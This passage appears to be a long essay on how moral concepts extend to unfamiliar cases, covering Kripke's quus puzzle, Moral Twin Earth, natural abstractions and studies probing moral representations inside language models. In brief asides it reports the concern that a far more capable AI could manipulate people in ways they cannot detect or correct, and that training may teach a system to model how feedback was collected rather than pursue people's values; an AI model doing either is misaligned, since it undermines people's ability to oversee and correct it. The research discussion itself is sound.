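Measurements can refute physical concepts but not moral ones. This difference doesn't show that moral concepts can't be revised or that moral questions have no correct answers. People have dropped moral concepts that no measurement refuted, such as the kind of honor that once obliged a man to fight a duel over an insult. A question can also have a correct answer that no experiment could reveal. Mathematicians don't test theorems in a laboratory, and a moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts independent of what anyone believes, can say that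 ethics is like mathematics in this way. But mathematics has its own version of the problem of what makes an answer correct in a new case.

### Plus and quus

In 1982 Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. Every sum she has done so far fits addition. It also fits a rule that Kripke called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

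Addition gives 125, and quus gives 5. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, Kripke's imaginary skeptic accepts the arithmetic but asks what fact about this person makes it true that she meant addition by "plus" all along, so that 125 is the answer that fits her meaning. To answer, she can use a perfect memory and every fact about her mind and behavior. Saying that she learned a general rule, such as counting two heaps together, doesn't help. She has only ever applied the words of that rule to small heaps, so the skeptic can reinterpret those words too.

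One reply is that she meant addition because she is disposed to give the sum, even for problems she never meets. But nobody can answer questions about numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so her dispositions also fit a version of quus that differs from addition only for such numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if her dispositions fixed what she meant, she would be right.

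Some numbers are too long for a person to add, but Simon Blackburn suggests she may still be disposed to add them, just as a glass is disposed to break if struck on a distant planet it could never reach. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could stay exactly as it is on that planet, whereas the person would need a brain the size of the universe to add the numbers. With such a brain she would also beat the world chess champion, but nobody thinks that gives her the ability now.

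David Lewis thought the obvious answer was correct, because adding continues in the same way as before, while quadding switches to something else at 57. In his view, some properties and rules are more natural than others, and when a person's usage fits several of them, her words refer to the most natural one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Critics could also object that a person knows what she means by "plus" without first working out which rule is most natural.

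Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to stop looking for such a fact. People say that someone means addition when her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes look like failed attempts at the same procedure. This practice is useful when, for example, someone buys five apples and relies on the grocer to count as she does. Critics object that a community can hold someone to a standard only if there are already facts about what complies with it, and those are the facts the skeptic denied. Others hold that meaning addition is a basic fact that nothing simpler explains, though Kripke thought this left it completely mysterious.

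Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the puzzle to language models. A community keeps correcting a speaker as new cases come up, but a model under test is scored only against a benchmark, which is a fixed set of cases already judged. Barman and colleagues conclude that success on a finite set of unusual problems does not show that a model has acquired the rule. This is logically correct, but no person could meet that standard either. Evidence about how a model gets its answers, such as what Nanda and colleagues found in the weights of their clock network, can't satisfy Kripke's skeptic, but it excludes many rules that fit the test scores.

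### What arithmetic has that morals may lack

Nobody's sums depend on solving Kripke's puzzle, because people agree on a procedure for new sums as well as on the answers to old ones. Two equations define addition for all whole numbers. If S(y) is the number after y, then

x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

Anyone who can count up by one can get from 68 + 0 to 68 + 57 in 57 steps, and none of these steps is a new kind of case. If two people get different answers, they can go through the steps together and find the mistake.

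A symmetry can also fix how a rule extends. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), which begins from quus, studies rules for lists whose results on long lists follow from their results on short ones. Reversing a list is a simple example. Deleting an item before reversing the list gives the same result as deleting it afterwards. So a learner can work out how to reverse a list of a thousand different items from how reversal orders each pair. A quus-like rule that reverses lists of up to 56 items and leaves longer ones alone would break this symmetry, because if you deleted an item from a list of 57, the remaining items would be reversed only if you deleted it before applying the rule.

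The moral counterpart would be to assume that removing one consideration from a case leaves the force of the others unchanged. Holists about reasons deny this. They think, for example, that learning the lender stole a borrowed book removes the reason to return it. People have procedures for hard moral questions, such as looking for consistency or imagining themselves in someone else's position. But two careful people can follow these procedures and still disagree, and a third person may be unable to point to a step where one of them made a mistake.

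### Moral words on two planets

If no agreed procedure determines the correct answer, the meaning of moral words might determine it. The philosopher Richard Boyd treats "good" much like "water". People used "water" long before chemists discovered that it refers to H₂O, and an unfamiliar liquid is water if it is H₂O, whatever people think of it. Horgan and Timmons (1996) quote Boyd's theory of reference in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*. Roughly, a word refers to a property when causal links between the property and the word's users tend, over time, to make what they say approximately true of that property.

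Boyd's fellow naturalist David Brink suggests that the relevant properties concern human needs, wants and capacities. On a view like this, whether it is wrong to give customers the drug that makes them report satisfaction depends on what the drug does to people, and everyone could get the answer wrong at first. People's verdicts would be evidence about a property, as measured positions are evidence about gravity.

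Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons think the comparison with water fails. The comparison draws on Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. When the inhabitants say "water", they refer to XYZ. If an Earthling says "water is H₂O" and a Twin Earthling says "water is not H₂O", both are right and they don't disagree.

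Horgan and Timmons then imagine Moral Twin Earth. Its people, the twins, have moral words that play the same part in their lives as ours do, but a different property regulates how they use them. Suppose ideal reflection would lead all humans to a moral theory based on consequences and all twins to one based on duties. A human says it is right to kill one person to save five, and a twin says it is not. On Boyd's theory, as Horgan and Timmons read it, "right" refers to different properties on the two planets, so both speakers may be telling the truth. They would disagree no more than citizens of two countries do when one says "the president is a crook" and the other says "the president is not a crook", each meaning their own president.

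Horgan and Timmons find this unbelievable. If the two peoples met, they would translate each other's moral words and argue about whether to kill the one. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words cannot simply refer to whatever property regulates their use.

Horgan and Timmons also think such a case probably exists on Earth. Putnam described his disagreement with his colleague Robert Nozick, who held that all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible. Both men had thought very carefully about their views, and Horgan and Timmons think it very unlikely that further reflection would have led them to agree. If different properties regulated Putnam's and Nozick's use of "wrong", Boyd's theory would imply that they meant different things by the word and so weren't really disagreeing.

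In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen (2018) replies that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to this objection, because it includes an epistemic constraint on reference. The passage that Horgan and Timmons quote does require more than causation, since a property has to influence people in a way that tends to make their statements true of it. So it isn't enough to stipulate that different properties cause people on two planets to say "right". Other philosophers deny that people need to share a meaning in order to disagree. If a human urges a crowd to do something and a twin urges them not to, the two are in conflict whatever their words refer to.

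But even a successful theory of reference might leave the practical question open. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows all the moral facts in our sense and all those in the twins' sense. She still has to decide which set to consult when she acts. A learner that had mastered both patterns would be in the same position.

### A pull toward one property

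Lewis's answer to the quus puzzle suggests another way to defend moral realism. Perhaps both planets' words refer to the same property because that property is much more natural than its rivals. Philosophers call this reference magnetism. Mark van Roojen has used the idea against Moral Twin Earth, as have Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a property about consequences fits 95% of humans' uses of the word "right" and 80% of the twins', while a property about duties fits 80% and 95%. If only usage counts, the two peoples refer to different properties. But if the consequence property gets 20 extra points for being more natural, it scores higher than the duty property among both humans (115 to 80) and the twins (100 to 95). Both peoples then refer to the consequence property and really do disagree, and the twins are mistaken wherever their judgments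 depart from it. With only 10 extra points, the duty property scores higher among the twins (95 to 90), so the two peoples again refer to different properties and don't really disagree.

So naturalness has to count for a lot, and it is unclear what makes a moral property natural. Lewis's examples of natural properties, such as electric charge, came from physics. If right acts share nothing that can be stated in non-moral terms, as defenders of shapelessness think, then rightness is hardly natural by the standards of physics. A defender of its naturalness could say instead that rightness is central to ethics in the way that charge is central to physics, but the twins would say the same about their property. The blog post *moral twin earth* (2011) contains a similar objection to naturalism in general. Humans and twins are on a par in every non-moral respect, so a naturalist cannot point to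 anything that shows which of two coherent moralities is true.

*Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams 2018) instead explains the stability of "wrong" through interpretation. On such accounts, a person's words and thoughts have the meanings given by the interpretation that makes the best sense of her. If making sense of people involves treating them as responsive to the reasons they really have, an interpreter may have grounds to read "wrong" the same way on both planets. This explanation openly relies on assumptions about what is true in ethics. It might explain how people manage to talk about the right answers, but someone who doesn't yet know those answers can't use it to find them.

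Reference magnetism would be encouraging for anyone training a network if networks also tended to learn the concepts it favors. Whether different learners settle on the same "natural abstractions" is an empirical question. Even if they do, that would not show that the concept they share is the one anyone ought to follow.

### Extending a concept by deciding

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts for people to discover, and some of them think that extending a moral concept to a new kind of case is partly a decision. Suppose a woman promises to repay a loan, then steps into a machine that copies her exactly, and two people step out. Do both of them owe the full amount, or does each owe half? The practice of promising developed among people who never divided in two, so an anti-realist can say that it doesn't yet settle the question and that people will have to decide.

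George Wilson takes a similar view of meaning in general. He thinks what people mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". Critics reply that this risks becoming subjectivism, where whatever seems right to people is right.

That worry is more pressing in ethics. When slave owners left the people they enslaved out of their moral rules, abolitionists thought the owners were wrong, not that the two sides had made different decisions about how to extend a concept. An anti-realist can agree, because the owners' view could not have survived full information and honest reflection on their own standards. This explains many moral mistakes, but not what would be mistaken about a community that was fully informed, perfectly consistent and cruel.

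Kripke's puzzle does not support anti-realism about morality in particular. If nothing makes one extension of past moral judgments correct because those judgments fit many rules, the same argument applies to "plus". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a related point about expressivists, who think moral claims express attitudes or plans and do not state facts. They still need facts about which actions accord with a given plan. An anti-realist therefore needs another reason to think that correct use is less determinate for moral words than for arithmetical ones, and the best is probably the lack of an agreed procedure.

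### Agreement in ordinary cases

People can usually ignore these disputes because the different views lead to the same answers in daily life. Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, explains this using correlated quantities. People with strong arms tend to have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. If the correlation is 0.9, people with arm strength 4 standard deviations above the mean have grip strength only 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, on average.

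Alexander thinks "happiness" covers a bundle of such quantities. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries rank highest when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries rank highest when they ask about meaning. A child learns the word from easy examples, such as a healthy millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These examples don't determine which quantity the word stands for. Two people could therefore give the same answer to 99.9% of questions about happiness and not notice that their concepts differ slightly until someone asks them whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

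In Alexander's view, moral theories had the same easy training data. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all agree that it is good to give to charity and bad to steal from the poor. At the limit of each view, the utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin and the believer spends eternity singing songs of praise, and neither regards the other's outcome as second best. So Alexander replaces the image of correlated quantities with a train map of the San Francisco Bay Area, where two lines share a track for several stops and then end up on opposite sides of the map. As with the earlier example of pleasure in cruelty, a learner could not work out which theory to follow from any number of agreed verdicts on charity and theft.

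*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* disputes the happiness example, arguing that meaning and positive emotion are negatively correlated because the most meaningful lives are a constant struggle. This doesn't affect the claim about morality. A more serious difficulty is that moral theories also disagree about ordinary life. Putnam and Nozick, for example, disagreed about public schools. Philosophers have also often adjusted their theories to match verdicts everyone already accepted, so agreement between the theories is weak evidence that they describe a common subject.

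Alexander says that the problem arises only for subjectivists like himself, who think ethics has to fit people's own conception of morality, and that a naturalist can just do whatever is actually good. He also finds both ends of the map repugnant, since he wants to follow all the lines at once. One commenter asks where this disgust comes from if there is no real moral system behind it. Another replies that people can have strong immediate reactions without a settled view that survives reflection. Both explanations are consistent with the disgust, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

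### How physicists extended temperature

Physicists had to deal with a similar separation when they measured temperature outside the familiar range. One kind of thermometer uses the expansion or pressure of a gas, and another uses the electrical resistance of a platinum wire. Anyone can mark both so that they read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, with equal divisions between and beyond. In the 1880s Hugh Callendar studied how far they differ elsewhere. If t is the reading of the gas thermometer, the platinum thermometer falls short of it by roughly

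1.5 × (t/100) × (t/100 − 1)

degrees. At 50 degrees this comes to −0.4, so the platinum reads very slightly high. At 800 degrees it comes to 84, and the platinum reads 716. Someone who had learned the word "temperature" from kitchens and sickrooms would have no way to tell which instrument was right about a furnace, and taking more readings with both would not have helped.

Theory provided a way out. Lord Kelvin defined temperature without relying on any particular substance. An ideal heat engine takes in heat Q₁ from a hot body at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ to a cold one at T₂, and Kelvin set

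T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Gas thermometers follow this scale closely, so physicists used them to correct platinum ones. Kelvin's definition was partly a choice, and he had proposed a different scale a few years earlier. But the quantity he chose also appears in the laws of radiation and chemical reactions, so physicists with quite different interests had the same reason to adopt it.

Even so, physicists had to work out how to extend the concept of temperature to new cases. Nuclei in a crystal, for example, can hold energy by flipping their magnetic direction without changing place. The familiar idea of temperature as the average energy of moving molecules doesn't cover this energy, and physicists have disputed whether such a system can have a negative absolute temperature.

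No moral theory has yet turned out to govern so many independent matters that supporters of other theories had to accept it, as Kelvin's did. A moral realist could take this history as a reason to think that ethics will eventually have such a theory, and nobody can rule that out. But platinum and gas thermometers always ranked two furnaces in the same order and differed only on how much hotter one was, whereas rival moral theories can rank two outcomes in opposite orders.

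### Extending concepts as people would

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, considers this kind of extension a large part of philosophy. In a 2026 essay written in his own name, he describes how philosophers propose an analysis of a concept, such as knowledge or right action, and test it on unusual cases. When the analysis conflicts with their intuitions, they adjust one or the other until the two fit together as well as possible, a state called reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith compares the familiar cases to training data. In his view, people use philosophy to decide what to do with a concept beyond those cases, and advanced AI systems will have to do a great deal of it.

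He deliberately says he wants them to do it in a "human-like" way rather than a "correct" one. There may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to the question of using pigs in medical experiments. People might still care that the extension follows their own way of reflecting, even if they can't describe it. If so, teaching an AI system to do ethics is more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it physics, where any intelligent species might reach the same methods.

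Carlsmith distinguishes being able to do such philosophy from being disposed to do it, which is close to the difference between having a concept and acting on it. He expects very advanced systems to know how people would extend their ethics. Getting the systems to extend it that way themselves is harder. It is also hard to check whether they have, because nobody learns whether a consensus in ethics is right the way a forecaster eventually learns whether a prediction came true.

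He doesn't think everything depends on this, since an AI system needs no subtle philosophy to classify killing everyone or lying about its motives as unacceptable. A slightly inhuman concept of honesty could be good enough if it gives acceptable results in the cases that arise. Manipulation is his main exception. A system far more intelligent than people could influence them in ways they can't follow, and it would have to work out which of those ways count as manipulation. If it extended the concept badly, people might not be able to notice or correct the mistake.

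A moral realist will object that if there are moral facts and people's reflection tends to miss them, a system that reflects as people do will miss them too. Carlsmith allows that human-like philosophy may also be correct in some absolute sense, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

Anti-realists have a different problem, because people may not reflect alike. Suppose two people share the same ten intuitions. One principle has a single clause and fits eight of them, and another has four clauses and fits all ten. Each person scores a principle by counting the intuitions it fits and subtracting a penalty for each clause. If the first person's penalty is 0.5, the longer principle scores higher, 8 to 7.5, but if the second person's is 1, the shorter one does, 7 to 6. The ten intuitions don't determine the penalty, so two people who agree on every case so far could reflect carefully and still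 apply different principles to the next one.

Carlsmith accepts that different people might extend their values differently even on reflection. He treats "whose philosophy?" as the same kind of question as "aligned to whom?" and doesn't try to answer either. So "as people would on reflection" gives a single answer only where people's reflection converges. *Moral twin earth* argues that consistency alone won't make all possible thinkers agree, and that any richer standard of good reflection already favors one moral view over others.

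The method of reflection also needs extending. People learned to weigh intuitions against principles on questions they could understand and situations they could more or less imagine. A system that applies the method to forms of influence no human can follow has to decide what counts as reflecting in the same way. Kripke's skeptic, who doubts that past uses of "plus" determine how to apply it to new numbers, can raise the same doubt about reflection.

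## Do language models form moral concepts of their own accord?

Carlsmith wants AI systems to extend moral concepts as people would. This would be easier if networks already formed similar concepts while learning to predict. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a reason to expect that they do in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He thinks some concepts fit the world better than others, so very different learners end up with the same ones. Researchers call this the natural abstraction hypothesis.

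### Trees, masses and distance

Wentworth's main example is a tree. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about its trees and could predict everything they do. But no part of the simulation would represent a tree, and anyone counting the trees would first have to work out which molecules belonged to which tree. So a system can predict perfectly without having the concept "tree" in any usable form.

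Many networks trained for prediction do have the concept, though. It often corresponds to a single neuron or one direction in activation space, across networks with different designs and training data.

According to Wentworth, networks need summaries because they have far too little capacity to track molecules. Most details of a tree, such as the pattern of its bark, make no difference to things far away, because noise in between masks their effects. A *natural abstraction* summarizes everything about a thing that does matter far away, and it stays roughly the same whichever distant things a learner is predicting.

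Gravity provides a simple illustration. Suppose a light rod of length 2a has equal weights at its ends, and a small object lies in line with the rod at a distance r from its middle. Compared with a single body of the same total mass at the middle, the rod pulls on the object more strongly by a factor of

(1 + x²) / (1 − x²)², where x = a/r

The factor is 2.2 at r = 2a, so the rod's shape matters a lot there, but it falls to 1.03 at r = 10a and 1.0003 at r = 100a. A learner that predicts the motion of distant objects needs the rod's total mass and position but can ignore its shape.

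Even so, a network may not form a concept that would be useful to it. The orbit network that Vafa and colleagues trained predicted the motion of planets almost perfectly without forming a usable concept of force. The hypothesis is also hard to test. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, very different AI systems seem to develop much the same concepts, but nobody has produced a good technical definition of a natural abstraction.

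### The things people value and the values themselves

Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction, like "tree". He compares people's values to a tree's branching pattern, which is part of the information the concept "tree" summarizes. In 2020 he estimated a roughly 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

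The claim that human values are natural abstractions has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that the things people care about, such as other people, pain and promises, are natural abstractions. The stronger version is that the values themselves are too, including how much each of those things counts. Wentworth said in a later comment that his 70% had been the probability that the weaker version and the natural abstraction hypothesis were both true, and he raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure about values themselves, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures. AISafety.info similarly says that any specific conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction, although some of the inputs to human values may be.

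The difference matters in a case like the drug that makes customers report satisfaction. A learner with good concepts of customers, drugs, satisfaction and consent could describe the case accurately and predict what would happen, but those concepts would not be enough for it to conclude that informed choice matters more than satisfaction.

Wentworth was also much less confident that a system would act on human values than that it would represent them. Even if a network formed a simple representation of them, he gave only a 10–20% chance that further training on data about what people want would lead it to pursue those values. Such data are always an imperfect proxy for those values, and the system might instead learn to model how people collected the data.

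### Boundaries that depend on what people value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, gave a reason for doubt in his 2008 essay *Unnatural Categories*. He argued that some categories have boundaries that only someone with particular values would draw.

Given a series of patients with increasingly severe brain damage, a scientist could measure which abilities each had lost and predict each one's behavior without deciding at what point a patient stops being a person. Other people draw that line because they have to decide how to treat the patient, and where they draw it depends on what they value about being a person. A rod's mass, by contrast, summarizes the rod's effects on distant objects regardless of what anyone values.

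One reply is that the world a learner has to predict includes people. A language model is trained on court rulings, medical guidelines and family arguments about such patients, and learning where people draw the line can help it predict these texts. A category may therefore be very useful for predicting what people write about these patients even if it is useless for predicting their brains.

This reply makes "natural" depend on whom the learner observes. A model trained only on medieval texts would presumably learn different moral boundaries, while its concept of a tree would differ much less. The reply also works best for cases that people have already discussed. For a new kind of case, the learner would have to understand why people draw moral boundaries where they do.

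Moral concepts in a language model are weak evidence for the general hypothesis, because the training text is full of words like "cruel" and "unfair", and people have already done much of the work of forming the concepts. A better test would use a learner that had never encountered moral language. For a language model, forming moral concepts "of its own accord" can only mean that nobody labeled the moral content of its training text.

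### Six moral directions

Several researchers have used Moral Foundations Theory to look for moral concepts inside language models. According to this psychological theory, human moral judgment draws on a few innate concerns. One version lists six: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of these foundations to tell moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length, structure and topic. The study used 32 pairs of sentences to train each probe and 8 more to test it. The language models were small, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants.

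A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights therefore define a direction, and the further a text's activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the probe classifies the text as moral. If u and v are two such directions, each scaled to length 1, their cosine similarity is

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + …

The result is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If all six moral directions had been nearly the same, the models would have had only a general detector of moral content. If all six had been at right angles, the models would have treated the foundations as unrelated.

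The average similarity in the main model was 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes in the same way for non-moral concepts, such as verb tense and sentiment. Their average similarity was 0.013, which is almost exactly a right angle. So the model distinguishes between the foundations but also represents something they have in common.

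The common part might be emotion rather than morality, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal tend to be upsetting. Comparing the moral sentences with emotional but non-moral ones would help settle this, but Reblitz-Richardson has not done so. The results also depend on the choice of neutral sentences. When the non-moral probes all used the same neutral sentences, the similarity between them rose to 0.53. The moral probes did not have this problem because each foundation had its own neutral sentences.

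The pattern appeared early in training. Before training, the average similarity was 0.06 and the probes did no better than chance. After 5,000 training steps, the similarity was 0.34 and the probes were right 97% of the time. This supports the prediction that a model can develop moral distinctions just by learning to predict text.

It is less clear that the models draw the same moral distinctions as psychologists. Moral Foundations Theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. The models did not show this grouping. In the smallest model, care and sanctity, which the theory separates, fell into the same cluster in 10 of 16 layers. But there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the statistical test could not have reached significance even if the predicted grouping had fitted best.

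A second set of moral examples, which other researchers had written and validated, gave a more worrying result. Reblitz-Richardson used the 7-billion-parameter model to compare the direction for each foundation in the two datasets. The similarities ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. These are well above chance in a space with 4,096 dimensions, but lower than the average similarity between different foundations within the first dataset, which was 0.41 by the same method. The second dataset had only five examples per foundation, so noise probably explains part of this, but a "care direction" clearly also depends on the sentences that researchers use to find it.

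### How moral conflicts combine

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 300 dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony.

If the model represented this dilemma simply as a mixture of care and authority, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane that contains the care and authority directions. To measure how close it comes, we can project the dilemma's direction onto that plane and square the length of the projection. The result is 1 if the direction lies in the plane and 0 if it is at right angles to it.

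When Reblitz-Richardson took the best layer for each pair of foundations, an average of 11.8% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of the two foundations that conflict in it. For planes of the wrong foundations, the average was only 4.4%. The model therefore represents a dilemma partly through its conflicting foundations, but most of the direction lies outside their plane.

A holist about reasons might take this as evidence that care and authority form a new whole when they conflict. Reblitz-Richardson similarly interprets the result as a sign that the model represents the tension itself before any verdict. But the dilemmas were written as little stories and the other sentences as plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson found that this difference in style probably explains part of the 88%. The dilemma probes were also trained only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral text, so they cannot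 show whether the model has reached a verdict about the nurse.

### Larger models and everyday posts

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found moral directions in larger models too. It examined 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the others were versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions.

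They used five foundations, leaving out liberty, and about 200 short scenarios for each. To find the direction for care, for example, they averaged a model's activations for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. Then they applied these directions to Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. This was a harder test than using more scenarios of the same kind, because people on Reddit write differently from psychologists.

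Posts about a foundation tended to lie further along its direction in all seven base models, though the effect was sometimes small. The probability that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post would be 0.5 by chance, and Yu and colleagues report only that it was above 0.55 in every result. They also chose the layer that separated the posts best for each model and foundation, which makes the results look somewhat better than if they had chosen the layer in advance.

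The base models already had these directions, and instruction training changed them. It made care easier to separate in the smaller Llama model and all five foundations harder to separate in the smallest Qwen model. In some layers of the base models, moral posts were on the wrong side of posts about social conventions. In the smaller Llama model, this happened in 33% of layers before instruction training and 4% afterwards.

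Yu and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect what models do. They pushed a model's activations along the direction for a foundation while it answered a standard moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's rating of that foundation's importance rose or fell roughly in proportion to the push. This is better evidence than a probe can give, but rating the importance of loyalty on a questionnaire is different from recognizing what loyalty requires in a new situation.

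Moral directions probably encode more than particular words. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) compares probes on English and Chinese text and finds that the middle layers represent morality in partly overlapping ways in the two languages. If models only recognized English words such as "betray", there would be little reason for overlap.

Yu and colleagues take their results as evidence that morality has several distinct dimensions rather than a single one, such as harm. That conclusion is too strong, because they had sorted the scenarios into five groups before they looked for five directions. When Reblitz-Richardson used a program to group moral sentences by their activations alone, the groups hardly matched the moral foundations. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the best result was 0.032.

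### Opposite acts with similar representations

The strongest evidence against well-formed moral concepts comes from *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026). Li, Teng and colleagues tested whether 23 models organize moral concepts around prototypes, as Churchland thinks people do, with some examples more typical than others. Hitting a stranger, for instance, is presumably more typical of harm than withholding a medical warning.

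The models often failed to separate opposed moral categories. They also often failed to reflect which examples people considered more typical of a category. Larger models and models at later stages of alignment training had the same problems.

This need not conflict with the probes that identify moral content almost perfectly, because the studies tested different distinctions. Reblitz-Richardson's care probe separates sentences about care or harm from neutral ones. It could do this perfectly even if the model represented kindness and cruelty in the same way, because both are relevant to care. Yu and colleagues mainly separated one kind of moral concern from another, while Li and colleagues tested whether models separate moral opposites.

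Even if a probe could tell kindness from cruelty, that difference might be a small part of what the model represents. Suppose each text has just two activations, one for whether the act is kind and a much larger one for whether it involves a child or a coworker. Now take a simple learner that sees one good act, comforting a child, and one bad act, sabotaging a coworker. It scores every text by its similarity to the good example minus its similarity to the bad one, measuring similarity by multiplying matching activations and adding the results:

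| Act | Kindness | Setting | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting a child | 1 | 5 | 52 |
| Mocking a child | −1 | 5 | 48 |
| Helping a coworker | 1 | −5 | −48 |
| Sabotaging a coworker | −1 | −5 | −52 |

A probe that used only the kindness column would classify all four acts correctly. But the learner classifies mocking a child as good and helping a coworker as bad, because it has mostly learned the difference between children and coworkers. If the two activations swapped sizes, so that kindness was 5 or −5 and setting was 1 or −1, the same learner would get all four acts right from the same two examples.

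So a moral distinction can be readable in a model without much affecting how the model generalizes. That fits the near-zero match between Reblitz-Richardson's unlabeled groups and the moral foundations. The video generators that matched objects by color before shape are similar, since in both cases the information is present but something less relevant dominates the comparison.

Li and colleagues tested whether changing the representation helps, using 251,334 human moral annotations to train models in two ways. Ordinary alignment training taught models to give the intended moral judgments, but it left the structure of their moral categories largely unchanged and made them more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. The second method trained no responses and instead adjusted the models' activations so that the similarities and differences between cases matched human judgments. These models improved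 less at stating moral judgments but became more robust to adversarial prompts.

Both methods used the same annotations, so the difference cannot come from one having more moral information. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that a concept's structure, as well as its labels, matters for generalization. It also counts against a strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because researchers would have had much less to correct if prediction alone gave models human-like moral categories.

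Wynn and colleagues had already tested in 2024 whether judging similarity as people do helps a learner with values. They collected human judgments of actions described in text, including how moral, honest or fair the actions were, and trained agents to choose between actions for rewards based on those judgments. Agents that judged similarity between actions more like people do explored more safely and generalized better. Tsu objects that "similar cases" means little until someone specifies a measure of similarity. People's own similarity judgments can serve as that measure, at least for actions they already understand.

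### Why a readable direction is not enough

A model may represent something moral without using it in its judgments. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied moral framing, where describing the same event differently may change a model's verdict. They could read the framing from the activations of a model trained only to predict text, but it had no causal effect on that model's judgment. After instruction training, it did affect the judgment, and its representation was 8.4 times more closely aligned with the one the model used for its verdict.

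Yu and colleagues shifted the answers of base models, so at least some moral representations can affect answers before instruction training. In the smaller Llama model, a push on these representations of the same relative strength had about three and a half times as much effect after instruction training as before, but in the Qwen models it had less effect. Later training may therefore increase or reduce the influence of a concept that a model formed while learning to predict text.

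A direction that a model uses may still be wrong for new cases. Even the number helix, which GPT-J uses to add, does not give the model a way to add 20-digit numbers. Reblitz-Richardson found a further problem with moral directions when moving probes from plain statements to dilemmas. In over 90% of pairs, the moral text still scored higher than its neutral partner. But the probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance at deciding whether a single text was moral, because the scores had shifted so that the old cutoff no longer worked.

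For example, suppose moral statements score 6, neutral statements score 2 and the probe's cutoff is 4. If moral stories score 3 and neutral stories score −1, the probe still ranks moral stories above neutral ones, but it classifies every story as neutral. The same error would matter more in a moral verdict, where a model might correctly rank one form of influence as more manipulative than another and still classify both as acceptable.

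The direction can also be wrong, even if it works perfectly on familiar cases. The main model in Reblitz-Richardson's study has 2,048 activations in each layer, so each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers, but it was trained on only 64 sentences. A linear probe that large can usually fit any labels on that few sentences, so its accuracy on them is little evidence that its direction is right. Its accuracy on held-back sentences is better evidence, but only for sentences of the same kind.

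For example, a probe for "good for the customer" trained on stories about refunds might have found a direction that tracks either satisfaction or informed choice. A story about the satisfaction drug could show which, because only a direction that tracks satisfaction would give it a high score.

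## Do models' moral judgments hold up on unfamiliar cases?

Asking a model for moral verdicts doesn't require interpreting its activations, but it shows only what the model states, not how it would act. To study extrapolation this way, researchers need cases unlike those in the training data and reference answers they can trust, and few tests have both.

### Rules and exceptions

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, an early test with over 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. The test excludes examples on which crowd workers disagreed and assumes ordinary circumstances. For instance, breaking into a building counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

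The best model averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on a "Hard Test". The Hard Test contained the same kinds of case, but they were chosen by adversarial filtering, which favors examples that models get wrong, to make superficial cues less useful. On the everyday morality part, a crude baseline that averages word meanings scored 44.0%, worse than guessing.

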